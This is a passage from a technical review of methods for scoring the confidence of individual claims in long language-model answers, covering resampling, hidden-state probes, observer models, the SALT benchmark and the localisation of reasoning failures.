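Splitting still helped the other scorers. The best AUROC for whole sentences was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for claims.

### Weaker rankings on science and geography

The best AUROC for each model was 0.73–0.80 on biographies but only 0.67–0.72 on science and geography. At 0.67, a false claim scores higher than a true one about a third of the time. The topics were also easy by research standards, since the study used the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles.

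Part of the explanation may be that silence meant something different there. Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores in each answer and compared the average with its accuracy. On biographies, entailment predicted accuracy better than non-contradiction for all five models. On science and geography, non-contradiction was the better predictor for all five. With Llama 4 Maverick, for example, the correlation was 0.38 for non-contradiction and 0.09 for entailment. Entailment still ranked single claims better in both sets, so this is only a hint that penalising silence suits some subjects less than others.

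Few of the scores were calibrated well enough to use as probabilities. Simple entailment had an ECE of 0.10–0.15 on biographies and 0.14–0.17 on science and geography. Of the 140 published combinations of claim scorer, model and prompt set, only three had an ECE below 0.10, and two of those came from asking the model for its confidence. Three of the graph scorers had an ECE of about 0.6 or more, even though they ranked claims fairly well. One of them, PageRank, produces scores that sum to 1 across all nodes, so in a large graph even a well-supported claim gets a tiny score.

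A reader who wants only to accept or reject claims needs a threshold instead of a probability. Bouchard and colleagues report that a threshold chosen on one set of prompts works almost as well on the other. For Llama 4 Maverick on science and geography, entailment had an F1 score of 0.844 with a threshold chosen for that set and 0.829 with the one chosen for biographies. But accepting every claim would also have given an F1 score of about 0.85, because about 73% of the claims were true.

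### Deleting the weakest claims

Even an imperfect ranking of claims can improve a text. Jiang and colleagues introduced the form of *uncertainty-aware decoding* tested here, in which a program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and a language model writes a new answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues found that deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%.

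The program also deletes many true claims. Of every 100 claims, 72 were true at the start. The program keeps 50, of which about 45 are true, so it deletes about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. The threshold also doesn't guarantee an error rate on new prompts, which conformal prediction can do under certain conditions.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the loss by drawing on claims from several answers instead of one. At a threshold where 95% of the remaining claims were true, their system kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative they tested.

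Deletion suits a list of facts better than an argument. With the example scores given earlier, a threshold of 0.6 would delete the explanation (3) and the prediction (4) from the invented argument. If the recommendation (5) survived, it would then rest on one small experiment, and the reader could not see that the author had relied on a weak forecast. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered answers sound more confident and hide the doubts, so their software also reports the original answer and the score of every claim. In research text, marking weak claims would usually be better than deleting them.

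### How confidence changes along a text

A claim's score also depends on its position in the answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divided each answer's claims, in order, into five equal parts and averaged the confidence in each part. Scores from resampling were lowest in the middle. When the model was asked to judge its own claims instead, confidence fell towards the end.

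They suggest that the dip in the middle comes from how models organise an answer. Openings and endings tend to make general statements, such as that someone had a significant impact in their field, and these recur in most samples. The middle covers particular events, and each new answer picks different ones. Some of the low scores there therefore reflect which events were picked rather than uncertainty about the facts.

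Similarly, a research report's introduction and conclusion would probably score well because they are general, while exact measurements and unusual objections in the middle would score badly unless the prompt supplied them. A conclusion such as "data quality matters for arithmetic" might appear in every sample even if the experiment didn't support it.

Resampling and self-assessment make partly different mistakes, so it helps to combine them. The paper does this with a weighted average whose weights shift when the two scores disagree:

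C = α′A + (1 − α′)B, where α′ = α + γ(B − A)

A and B are the two confidences, α is the usual weight and γ is a small constant. For Llama3-8B on biographies, the better resampling score had an ECE of 10.0%. Adding the model's own rating of each claim cut this to 4.1% and raised AUROC to 0.852, even though the ratings alone had an ECE of 26.8%. Combining two kinds of self-assessment did not produce a similar improvement.

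### When one false premise supports a whole text

When a model mistakes a person's profession, its other claims about that person can be wrong for the same reason. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B five times about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of the five answers described Byrne as an Irish architect. One of those three also described an architecture firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The claim that Byrne is an architect still had a consistency score of 3/5, or 0.60.

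Fan and colleagues argue that models invent details to fit what they have already written. A false opening makes certain continuations likely, so answers that share that opening support one another. To avoid this, they ask about each claim in a new session, without the earlier text. When asked for Byrne's profession three times, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

The model then estimates how far each new answer contradicts the claim and everything before it in the original text. The *faithfulness* F of the claim is 1 minus the average contradiction. Here the estimates were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so F = 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. (The first answer agreed with the claim, so 0.5 looks like an error by the model.) Each claim also takes on some of the suspicion from earlier claims, and the effect fades with distance:

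W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

The constant λ sets how fast the weight fades. The paper multiplies this weight by the consistency score to get the claim's uncertainty. As printed, the formula would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no other answer supports, so the experiments presumably used the share of answers that do *not* support the claim.

Across six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for simple entailment. On a wider range of topics, IUQ averaged 0.740 and simple entailment 0.723. The test used only 50 subjects from each set. IUQ needs about 47% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the graph method.

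To test their explanation, Fan and colleagues checked the new answers against the claims that come *after* the one being scored. If models invent facts to fit earlier text, this should help less. On biographies, it helped less for all six models, but the average AUROC was still about 0.846. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement on biographies remains without the earlier text, so the explanation can account for only part of it.

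Asking the model new questions does not reveal every made-up claim. One of the false claims was that Byrne had won an architecture award. When asked about awards, the model named different ones, but a person can win several, so the claim still scored 0.72 for faithfulness. Only its low consistency score of 0.20 suggested that it was false.

A research argument depends on its early claims even more than a biography does. If a report misidentifies the experiment in its first paragraph, its numbers, explanation and advice will all fit the wrong experiment. Resampling only the last step while keeping the earlier ones fixed would hide the mistake, because every sample would start from it. Similarly, if the prompt contains the result file from the wrong run, every answer will probably repeat the wrong number, which will then score close to 1.

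### Errors that never change

Resampling cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this problem is using trivia and school science questions. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 new answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested scorers on two sets of equal size, each half errors and half correct answers. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, while those in the other all changed between samples.

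Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the changing errors and 0.36–0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The second result follows largely from the definition, because every self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. Some correct answers vary a little, so semantic entropy can rate these errors as more reliable than correct answers. Methods that do not depend on agreement between samples, including *probes* (classifiers trained on a model's activations), also did worse on the self-consistent errors.

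In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that changed between samples became much rarer as models grew from 1–3 billion parameters to 70–72 billion. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. If this pattern continues in today's much stronger models, resampling will detect a smaller share of their mistakes.

There are similar signs in biographies, where Zhang and colleagues found a weaker correlation between uncertainty and accuracy for GPT-4, the most accurate of their six models (−0.60), than for the others (−0.71 to −0.85). They attribute this partly to GPT-4's tendency to decline to answer when it lacks knowledge, which leaves fewer uncertain answers to detect.

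Comparing answers from models of different families should expose many factual errors that one model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The comparison would probably help less with misconceptions common in the research literature, since both models would have learned them from the same papers.

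Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random choices made during sampling. They say it does not cover false beliefs learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning. But the errors in a research argument can easily be systematic. A model that always mistakes correlation for causation will give the same wrong explanation every time, so resampling will assign that explanation high confidence.

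### Questions with several good answers

Resampling can also make a sound claim look doubtful. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores of every type rise when a question has several valid answers. If a model can give five good answers, its samples will vary among them, and that variation will be scored as a lack of knowledge. The methods work best when a question is clear and has one answer.

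Sampled answers sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives an example in which different answers interpreted "in 1920" differently. When the researchers clarified questions like this, the disagreement fell sharply. A program could therefore clarify the prompt and sample again before reporting low confidence.

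Clarifying the prompt would not help with the explanation (3). The error rate might have fallen for three reasons at once: the model memorised less, many of the duplicates contained wrong answers, and arithmetic now made up more of the training data. If each new answer named one of these causes and all three came up equally often, each would score about 0.33 even though all three were true. A model guessing between three causes would produce the same scores.

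A more specific question, such as "Did less memorisation contribute to the fall?", could separate the two cases. But this question suggests its own answer, like "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", and a model that tends to agree would answer yes for all three causes whether or not it had evidence for them.

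## Scoring claims from activations, tested on fact-checked answers

Resampling needs several extra answers to every prompt, and it can't detect a mistake that appears in all of them. Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can also examine its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations to estimate whether a piece of text is wrong. It adds very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. Users can't access the activations of commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so the probes described here all use open models, with at most 70 billion parameters.

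*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests on long answers. Its probes flag wrong names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

### From token scores to a score for a span

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

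pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for token i, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an error, so the confidence is 1 − pᵢ. Training adjusts only w and b. Obeso and colleagues attach the probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers.

A name or date usually takes up several tokens, which together form a *span*. The span gets the highest score of any token in it. Suppose a text gives someone's birth year as 2002 when the true year is 2001, and the probe produces these invented scores:

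| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The span scores 0.85, so a program would flag it. The average is only 0.25, because most of the phrase is correct.

### Labels from a model with web search

Training a probe requires text with the errors already marked. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, covering specialised topics, biographies, famous court cases and research questions that call for citations. In the new prompts, they also asked for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent some.

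Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as errors. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event was an error. For the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, training used about 25,000 labelled answers.

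Obeso and colleagues audited these labels in two ways. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so few items the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

At these error rates, a text with 20 wrong entities and 80 right ones would get about 16 correct flags and 13 false ones, so nearly half of the entities labeled wrong in the training data would be right. The test labels come from the same process, so the AUROC figures below measure agreement with an imperfect annotator. A probe could raise its score by copying the annotator's biases, such as a tendency to mark obscure facts as wrong. Using labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, changed AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two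 annotators may share these biases.

### Rewarding one high score in a wrong span

Training reduces the *loss*, which for a single score p is usually −log p if the label is "wrong" and −log(1 − p) if it is "right". If the annotator marks the whole phrase "born in 2002" as wrong, a token-by-token loss penalises the probe for its low scores on "born" and "in", although nothing is wrong with those words. The average loss per token here is 2.47. If only the highest score counts, the loss is −log 0.85, or 0.16.

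Obeso and colleagues combine the two approaches:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ × ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers the labelled spans, with the maximum taken over the tokens in each span. The loss ℓ is the one just described, and y is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for the far more numerous tokens outside. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Every token contributes to the loss at first, but by the end a wrong span needs only one high-scoring token, while a correct span still needs low scores on all its tokens.

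A second version of the probe is trained together with *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters improve detection but change the model's behaviour. With the weak safeguard used for the main results, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B's answers won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's word probabilities raised the win rate to 53% and lowered AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

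### Results on long answers, medicine and mathematics

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two columns show the share of errors each probe catches at a threshold that also flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | AUROC: semantic entropy | AUROC: linear probe | AUROC: probe with adapters | Errors caught: linear | Errors caught: with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
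| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% | 65% |

On long answers, the probes catch roughly two-thirds of the errors at that threshold. In the text with 20 wrong entities and 80 right ones, the probe with adapters would flag about 14 wrong ones and 8 right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

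They also tested a program that stops the model and substitutes "I don't know" whenever a token scores above 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from about 55 per 100 questions to 9, and its correct answers fell from 21 to 10.

The gap between the probes and semantic entropy probably overstates the probes' advantage over resampling. The researchers took the text before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. Many different continuations can be correct, so some of that variation does not reflect doubt. The researchers did not test the simple entailment score that did best in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.58–0.68.

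The medical result is encouraging because no HealthBench prompts appeared in training. But the training prompts did include medical topics, so the test covered new kinds of question more than a new subject. The type of answer seems to matter more, since probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind in AUROC on long answers, however many examples they had.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret. A solution has no entities to label, so its score is the highest score of any token in it, and its label records only whether the final answer is right. The test therefore doesn't show whether the probe can find the step that failed, a task other probes attempt. Longer solutions also have more chances to contain a high-scoring token, so if harder problems lead to longer solutions, part of the AUROC may reflect length. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy (0.85) did as well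 as the linear probe.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, using the same kind of labels on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They report that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but the share of errors caught at 10% false alarms rose only from 69% to 70%. For both probes, the published AUROC matches the published accuracy to four decimal places, so one of the two columns is probably wrong.

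Access to activations helps more in some settings than in others. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including code, summaries and scientific reasoning. Detectors with more access to the model reached higher peak scores but did not reliably beat the others. The benchmark has labels only for whole responses, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across different tasks.

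### When every name is right and the claim is wrong

Obeso and colleagues chose entities over claims because an entity such as a date has a clear first and last token, which lets its label apply directly to activations. A program can also flag an entity as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

They acknowledge that this misses many relational errors, where a text states a false connection between real things. The annotator caught some of these by marking longer phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But half of the marked spans had five tokens or fewer, and only about a tenth had more than 13.

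In the invented argument about duplicate documents, the obvious entities are the two error rates in the measurement (2), 40% and 34%. An annotator might also mark "a hundred times larger" in the prediction (4). The explanation (3) contains no names, dates or numbers, so this method would probably give it no score. Even if the explanation correctly named a real researcher and dataset, the error rate could still have fallen for another reason.

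The labeling method would also work badly for the measurement. Its numbers are unpublished, so the annotator should answer "insufficient information", which counts as an error. A probe trained on many such labels could learn to flag results just because they are new.

### Connecting rewritten claims to tokens

Activations belong to the tokens that the model wrote, so a probe for whole claims has to match each claim to those tokens. This is an *alignment problem* because an extractor rewrites each claim. For example, the context that Claimify adds in brackets, such as "[In the authors' experiment,]", has no tokens in the original sentence.

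Some methods match each claim to the original tokens that express it. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) does this and combines the token scores into a score for the claim. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) instead trains an "uncertainty head", a small network attached to an unchanged model, to score claims. *Gaokerena* (2026), which builds on that method for Persian medical answers, explains that tokens in false claims are labeled 1 during training and tokens in true claims are labeled 0, while all other tokens, including punctuation and very common words, are ignored.

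Matching works well for separate facts but less well for arguments, because claims in an argument share tokens. Explanation (3) contains two factual claims and a causal claim linking them. If the causal claim is false, its tokens should be labeled 1, but most of them also belong to the factual claims, which may be true. The word "because" distinguishes the causal claim from the other two, but a filter for common words might remove it from training.

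Researchers can also avoid matching by running the rewritten claim through a model and probing the new activations. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, do this with either the original model or a smaller one. They use an automatic fact-checker to label the training data, but the trained probe runs without it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that its probes worked well enough only when the original prompt came before the claim.

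A biography prompt supplies the missing context by naming the person. The explanation (3) would probably also need the measurement and a description of the experiment. With that context, this approach could score an unstated premise such as "results on small models carry over to large ones", even though it has no tokens in the text. But the new activations come from a model processing a finished claim, so they may differ from those of the model that wrote it.

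### Whether the scores measure the model's own confidence

Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through the other models and their probes. AUROC was usually only 0.02–0.04 lower than when a model processed its own text. The drop should have been much larger if the probes measured something private to the model that wrote the text.

This result is useful in practice because a separate *observer* model can check text from any source, and other researchers have built detectors that work this way. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an observer a source text followed by a continuation and trained a linear probe to detect continuations that the source text did not support. The probe's F1 score was 0.97–0.99 on news articles but 0.75 on short stories that ended in a logical contradiction.

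In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) averaged an observer's activations over a whole response and used a probe to test whether supplied documents supported it. A single probe worked on text from six models, including GPT-4. The four observers reached AUROCs of 0.879–0.894, and leaving a model's text out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Both observer studies test whether the supplied text supports a response, not whether the response is true. In the invented argument, this kind of test would suit the citation (1) if the observer had the earlier paper, or the measurement (2) if it had the logs.

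An observer can't measure the writer's confidence directly, because it has no access to the writer's activations. Its score might instead reflect superficial features of the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logic problems and predicted which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict labels, ten visible features such as length and completeness gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. Errors in polished research text are harder to see, but the result shows that probe studies need this kind of baseline, which Obeso and colleagues did not include.

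Two results also suggest that the probes use more than superficial features. In Obeso and colleagues' study, AUROC was similar within each category of entity, such as dates or people. A probe that had only learned that citations are wrong more often than place names would do no better than chance within a category. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length, AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

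In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Some invalid conclusions only swapped the roles in a valid one, so they looked equally plausible. On these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the activations must have encoded whether the conclusion followed.

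Most of that judgement could also be recovered without a probe, from the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which gave an AUROC of 0.887. The model answered "yes" every time because every difference fell on the same side of its decision threshold. When the researchers changed the task to following a long path on a grid, which the model could not do, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58. A probe is therefore unlikely to show whether explanation (3) is true if the model has not worked that out.

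This suggests a third possibility besides private confidence and superficial features. Activations in two models may signal that the same date is false because both models have learned the right one. Results from Obeso and colleagues fit this explanation. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did worse on text from larger models, which may contain facts that a smaller model has not learned. *FacLens* (2025) similarly found that different models' activations show similar signs of a coming error on the same factual question.

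In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's activations hold private information about its own correctness. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only the activations that the question produced, either in that model or in another. Across full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's correctness was a good predictor of another's.

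The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than other models' activations did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, 0.015–0.034 AUROC when they added a larger model to the comparison. It grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory. On mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one of the two datasets other models' activations often worked better.

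Probe scores are therefore best read as an informed reader's estimate of whether the text is right, with a small contribution from the writer's own state when the claim is a remembered fact. An explanation such as (3) depends more on reasoning than on recall. Nobody has tested whether such explanations behave like mathematics, but if they do, an open model could score a closed model's arguments with little loss. That score would be much weaker evidence of whether the writer's "because" matched the writer's own confidence.

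## Tests on mathematics, logic and code, where correctness can be computed

A program can compute the product of two matrices or the output of a function, but not why an error rate fell. Tests on tasks with computable answers need no fact-checker, so a poor result can't be blamed on bad labels. The outputs can also be long, and in some tasks later parts depend on earlier ones, as they do in an argument.

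### What wrong labels do to a comparison

A fact-checker that makes random mistakes makes every useful confidence score look worse than it is, and the best scores lose the most. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, derive the size of the effect for a test with equal numbers of true and false claims:

measured AUROC ≈ A − ε(2A − 1)

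Here A is the true AUROC and ε is the share of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.90 for a perfect scorer, 0.74 for a scorer with a true AUROC of 0.80, and 0.66 for one with a true AUROC of 0.70. The gap between the last two shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, which makes it harder to tell which scorer is better.

Random fact-checking mistakes shrink the measured differences between scorers without reversing them on average, but systematic mistakes can put the wrong scorer first if it shares the fact-checker's biases. Such shared biases may have raised the scores of Obeso and colleagues' entity probes. If their annotator had made random mistakes at the rates they measured in an audit, even a perfect scorer would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.82, yet their probes reached 0.87–0.90 on long answers. Either the annotator was more accurate on real answers than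 in the audit, or the probes learned some of its mistakes.

### Six tasks with one right answer

To remove this problem, Amit and colleagues built SALT, a benchmark whose problems each have exactly one correct long answer. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six main tasks. Newer models have since replaced those two.

| Task | What the model must write | Units to judge |
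|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from some formulas, with its value | 8,410 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence (A becomes T, C becomes G, and vice versa) | 28,972 |
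| Words collection | All the words of one category in a passage, in order | 6,000 |

A unit is the smallest part of the answer that means something alone, such as one entry of a matrix. A program compares each unit with the one in the same position in the correct answer, and only exact matches count as correct. If an entry should be 135, then −135 and 13 are both wrong.

These labels contain no errors of judgement, but the program can mark a correct item wrong because it is in the wrong place. If a model leaves out the second word of a list, all later words shift by one position and the program marks them wrong. When Amit and colleagues aligned the model's list with the correct one before comparing them, measured accuracy rose, especially in the logic task. They kept the strict position-by-position comparison for their main results because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still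 a mistake.

### Ranking across many texts and within one

An AUROC can pool units from many texts or compare only units from the same text. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to all ten claims in an easy report, nine of which are true, and 0.3 to all ten claims in a hard report, only one of which is true. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most true claims are in the easy report and most false ones are in the hard report. Within either report, its AUROC is 0.5. A reader could use these scores to decide which report to distrust, but not to choose which claims to check within a report.

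Someone reading a single argument needs scores that rank the correct units within it above the incorrect ones, and SALT's results for this are poor. For many models, the AUROC within one answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Correct and incorrect units received largely overlapping scores in every task.

Amit and colleagues found larger units easier to rank, with significantly higher pooled AUROC for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. The gap was small for DNA translation and much larger for words collection, which they only partly explain. Because this comparison pools answers, some of the improvement may also come from separating easy problems from hard ones.

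On biographies, by contrast, Bouchard and colleagues' resampling scores were better at ranking single claims than whole sentences. SALT's best scores come from token probabilities, so the best unit size probably depends on both the scorer and the text. In a research argument, whole steps would be worth scoring as well as single claims.

### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Amit and colleagues compared two kinds of scores. The first combines the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in a unit. The second comes from asking the model either to give a number or to say whether a part of its answer is true. Scores from token probabilities were significantly better for ranking and calibration.

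There are several ways to combine the probabilities. Suppose a model writes 135 as two tokens, "13" with probability 0.5 and "5" with probability 0.9. The product is 0.45, the mean is 0.70 and the maximum is 0.9. The product, which the paper computes as a sum of logarithms, gave the best ranking, probably because a number is right only if all its tokens are right. The maximum and several other combinations were better calibrated than the product after rescaling.

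The rescaling method with the lowest ECE sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin. This made the ranking worse because all units in a bin get the same score.

Without rescaling, calibration got worse as the answer went on. The ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. A reader who found the early scores trustworthy would have been misled by the later ones, and the later claims in a research argument usually include the conclusion.

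The advantage of token probabilities may not carry over to prose. Each SALT problem has one correct string, so a low probability usually means doubt about the content. A model could word explanation (3) in the invented argument in hundreds of ways, and a low probability might only mean that it was choosing between "memorise" and "remember". Amit and colleagues also checked whether the scores ranked in the same order on other tests. For whole lines, the ranking agreed fairly well with the one on AIME, a mathematics competition (a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC), but only weakly with the one on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

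### More accurate answers, harder to rank

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of working before they answer. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, produces a milder version of this. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one of them trained to reason. Reasoning raised accuracy by a relative 78% but lowered AUROC by a relative 23%, which would take an AUROC of 0.70 down to 0.54.

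The evidence for a drop is stronger than the evidence for its size. An appendix to the same paper gives medians that are much smaller than the 23% and hard to reconcile with it: about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 11.6% for the two together.

The models were better calibrated with reasoning, but in a statistical analysis, higher accuracy accounted for the whole improvement. Their confidence became no more informative.

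The drop in AUROC may come partly from where the researchers measured confidence. They scored only the final answer, not the working before it. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has usually settled on every number and is mostly copying, so it gives high probabilities to wrong numbers as well as right ones. An AI agent that writes a report from its own notes could have the same problem. A number copied from the wrong run would get high confidence, as it would with resampling.

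### Earlier errors cause later ones

In SALT, a unit is much more likely to be wrong when earlier units are wrong. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, about half of the next units were right. That alone doesn't show that errors cause more errors, because a hard problem produces mistakes both early and late.

Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task. They chose a position in a model's own answer and edited some of the earlier units, either correcting mistakes or introducing them. The model then wrote the unit at that position again, and they compared the result with what it wrote there after the unedited text. The correct complement depends only on the input sequence, so earlier mistakes should make no difference.

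Averaged over the range of edits, adding errors lowered the chance of a correct unit by 23 percentage points, while removing errors raised it by 12. When the analysis separated the two effects, the share of correct units in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten units, so a mistake can reduce accuracy long after the model makes it.

Even when everything before a unit was correct, its estimated chance of being correct also fell with length, from 0.92 at the start of an answer to about 0.23 at the longest lengths tested. Nearly all of the fall happened within the first 67 units. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so this result is weaker than the one about errors.

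The DNA experiment isolates a way that errors spread without logic, since no unit in the task follows logically from another. In a research argument, errors can also spread in the way Fan and colleagues described, when a model invents later claims to fit an earlier false one. The DNA result also suggests that correcting an early claim and regenerating the rest would help, though perhaps less than the original error hurt.

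### Finding the step after which a solution cannot recover

A reasoning model's *trace*, the working it writes before its answer, might show where an argument went wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that, in mathematics and logic, how a model's token-level uncertainty rises and falls over a trace predicts whether its final answer is right, although the average curves for right and wrong traces overlap. To correct a wrong answer, a user would also want to know which step to repair.

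Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define that step by what the model can still achieve after it. They cut a failed trace off at a given step, have the model continue from there several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. Here are invented results for one failed trace, with eight continuations from each step (step 0 is the bare problem):

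| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful continuations | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best success rate at this step or later | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The *failing step* is the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 0.1. In this example it is step 5. Step 3 doesn't count, even though all eight continuations from it failed, because the rate was above 0.1 again at step 4.

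This procedure sorts failed traces into three types. In a *capability gap*, the rate is already at or below 0.1 before the model starts. A *near miss* stays recoverable to the end, so another attempt from the last step could still succeed. The third type, called a PIT in the paper and *derailed* here, starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through. Subhnil and colleagues gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Of the 8B model's failed traces, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were derailed and 9% were near misses.

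They then trained a probe on the models' activations to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. But at the last step of the 8B model's traces, it gave 81% of the derailed traces, 80% of the capability gaps and 47% of the near misses at least a 0.5 probability of a right answer.

A calibrated probe can miss this many failures because failures were rare. About 83% of the 8B model's answers were right, so a probe that always gave 0.83 would be calibrated and would miss every failure at a cutoff of 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. It is more worrying that the probe tended to give higher confidence to derailed traces, which had passed the point of recovery, than to near misses, which the model could still have saved. This may be because a derailed trace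 has settled on its wrong answer, while a near miss still shows signs of doubt.

However, a second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two types in the opposite order from the same activations, so the activations alone don't determine the order. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the different labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

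### Probes that read length or format

The probe's AUROC for predicting a right answer was 0.81 for both models. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace contained checking or backtracking sentences, how long the sentences were and where the final answer appeared. That classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the probe with using the activations only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the classifier's, and the difference was smaller than that for both models.

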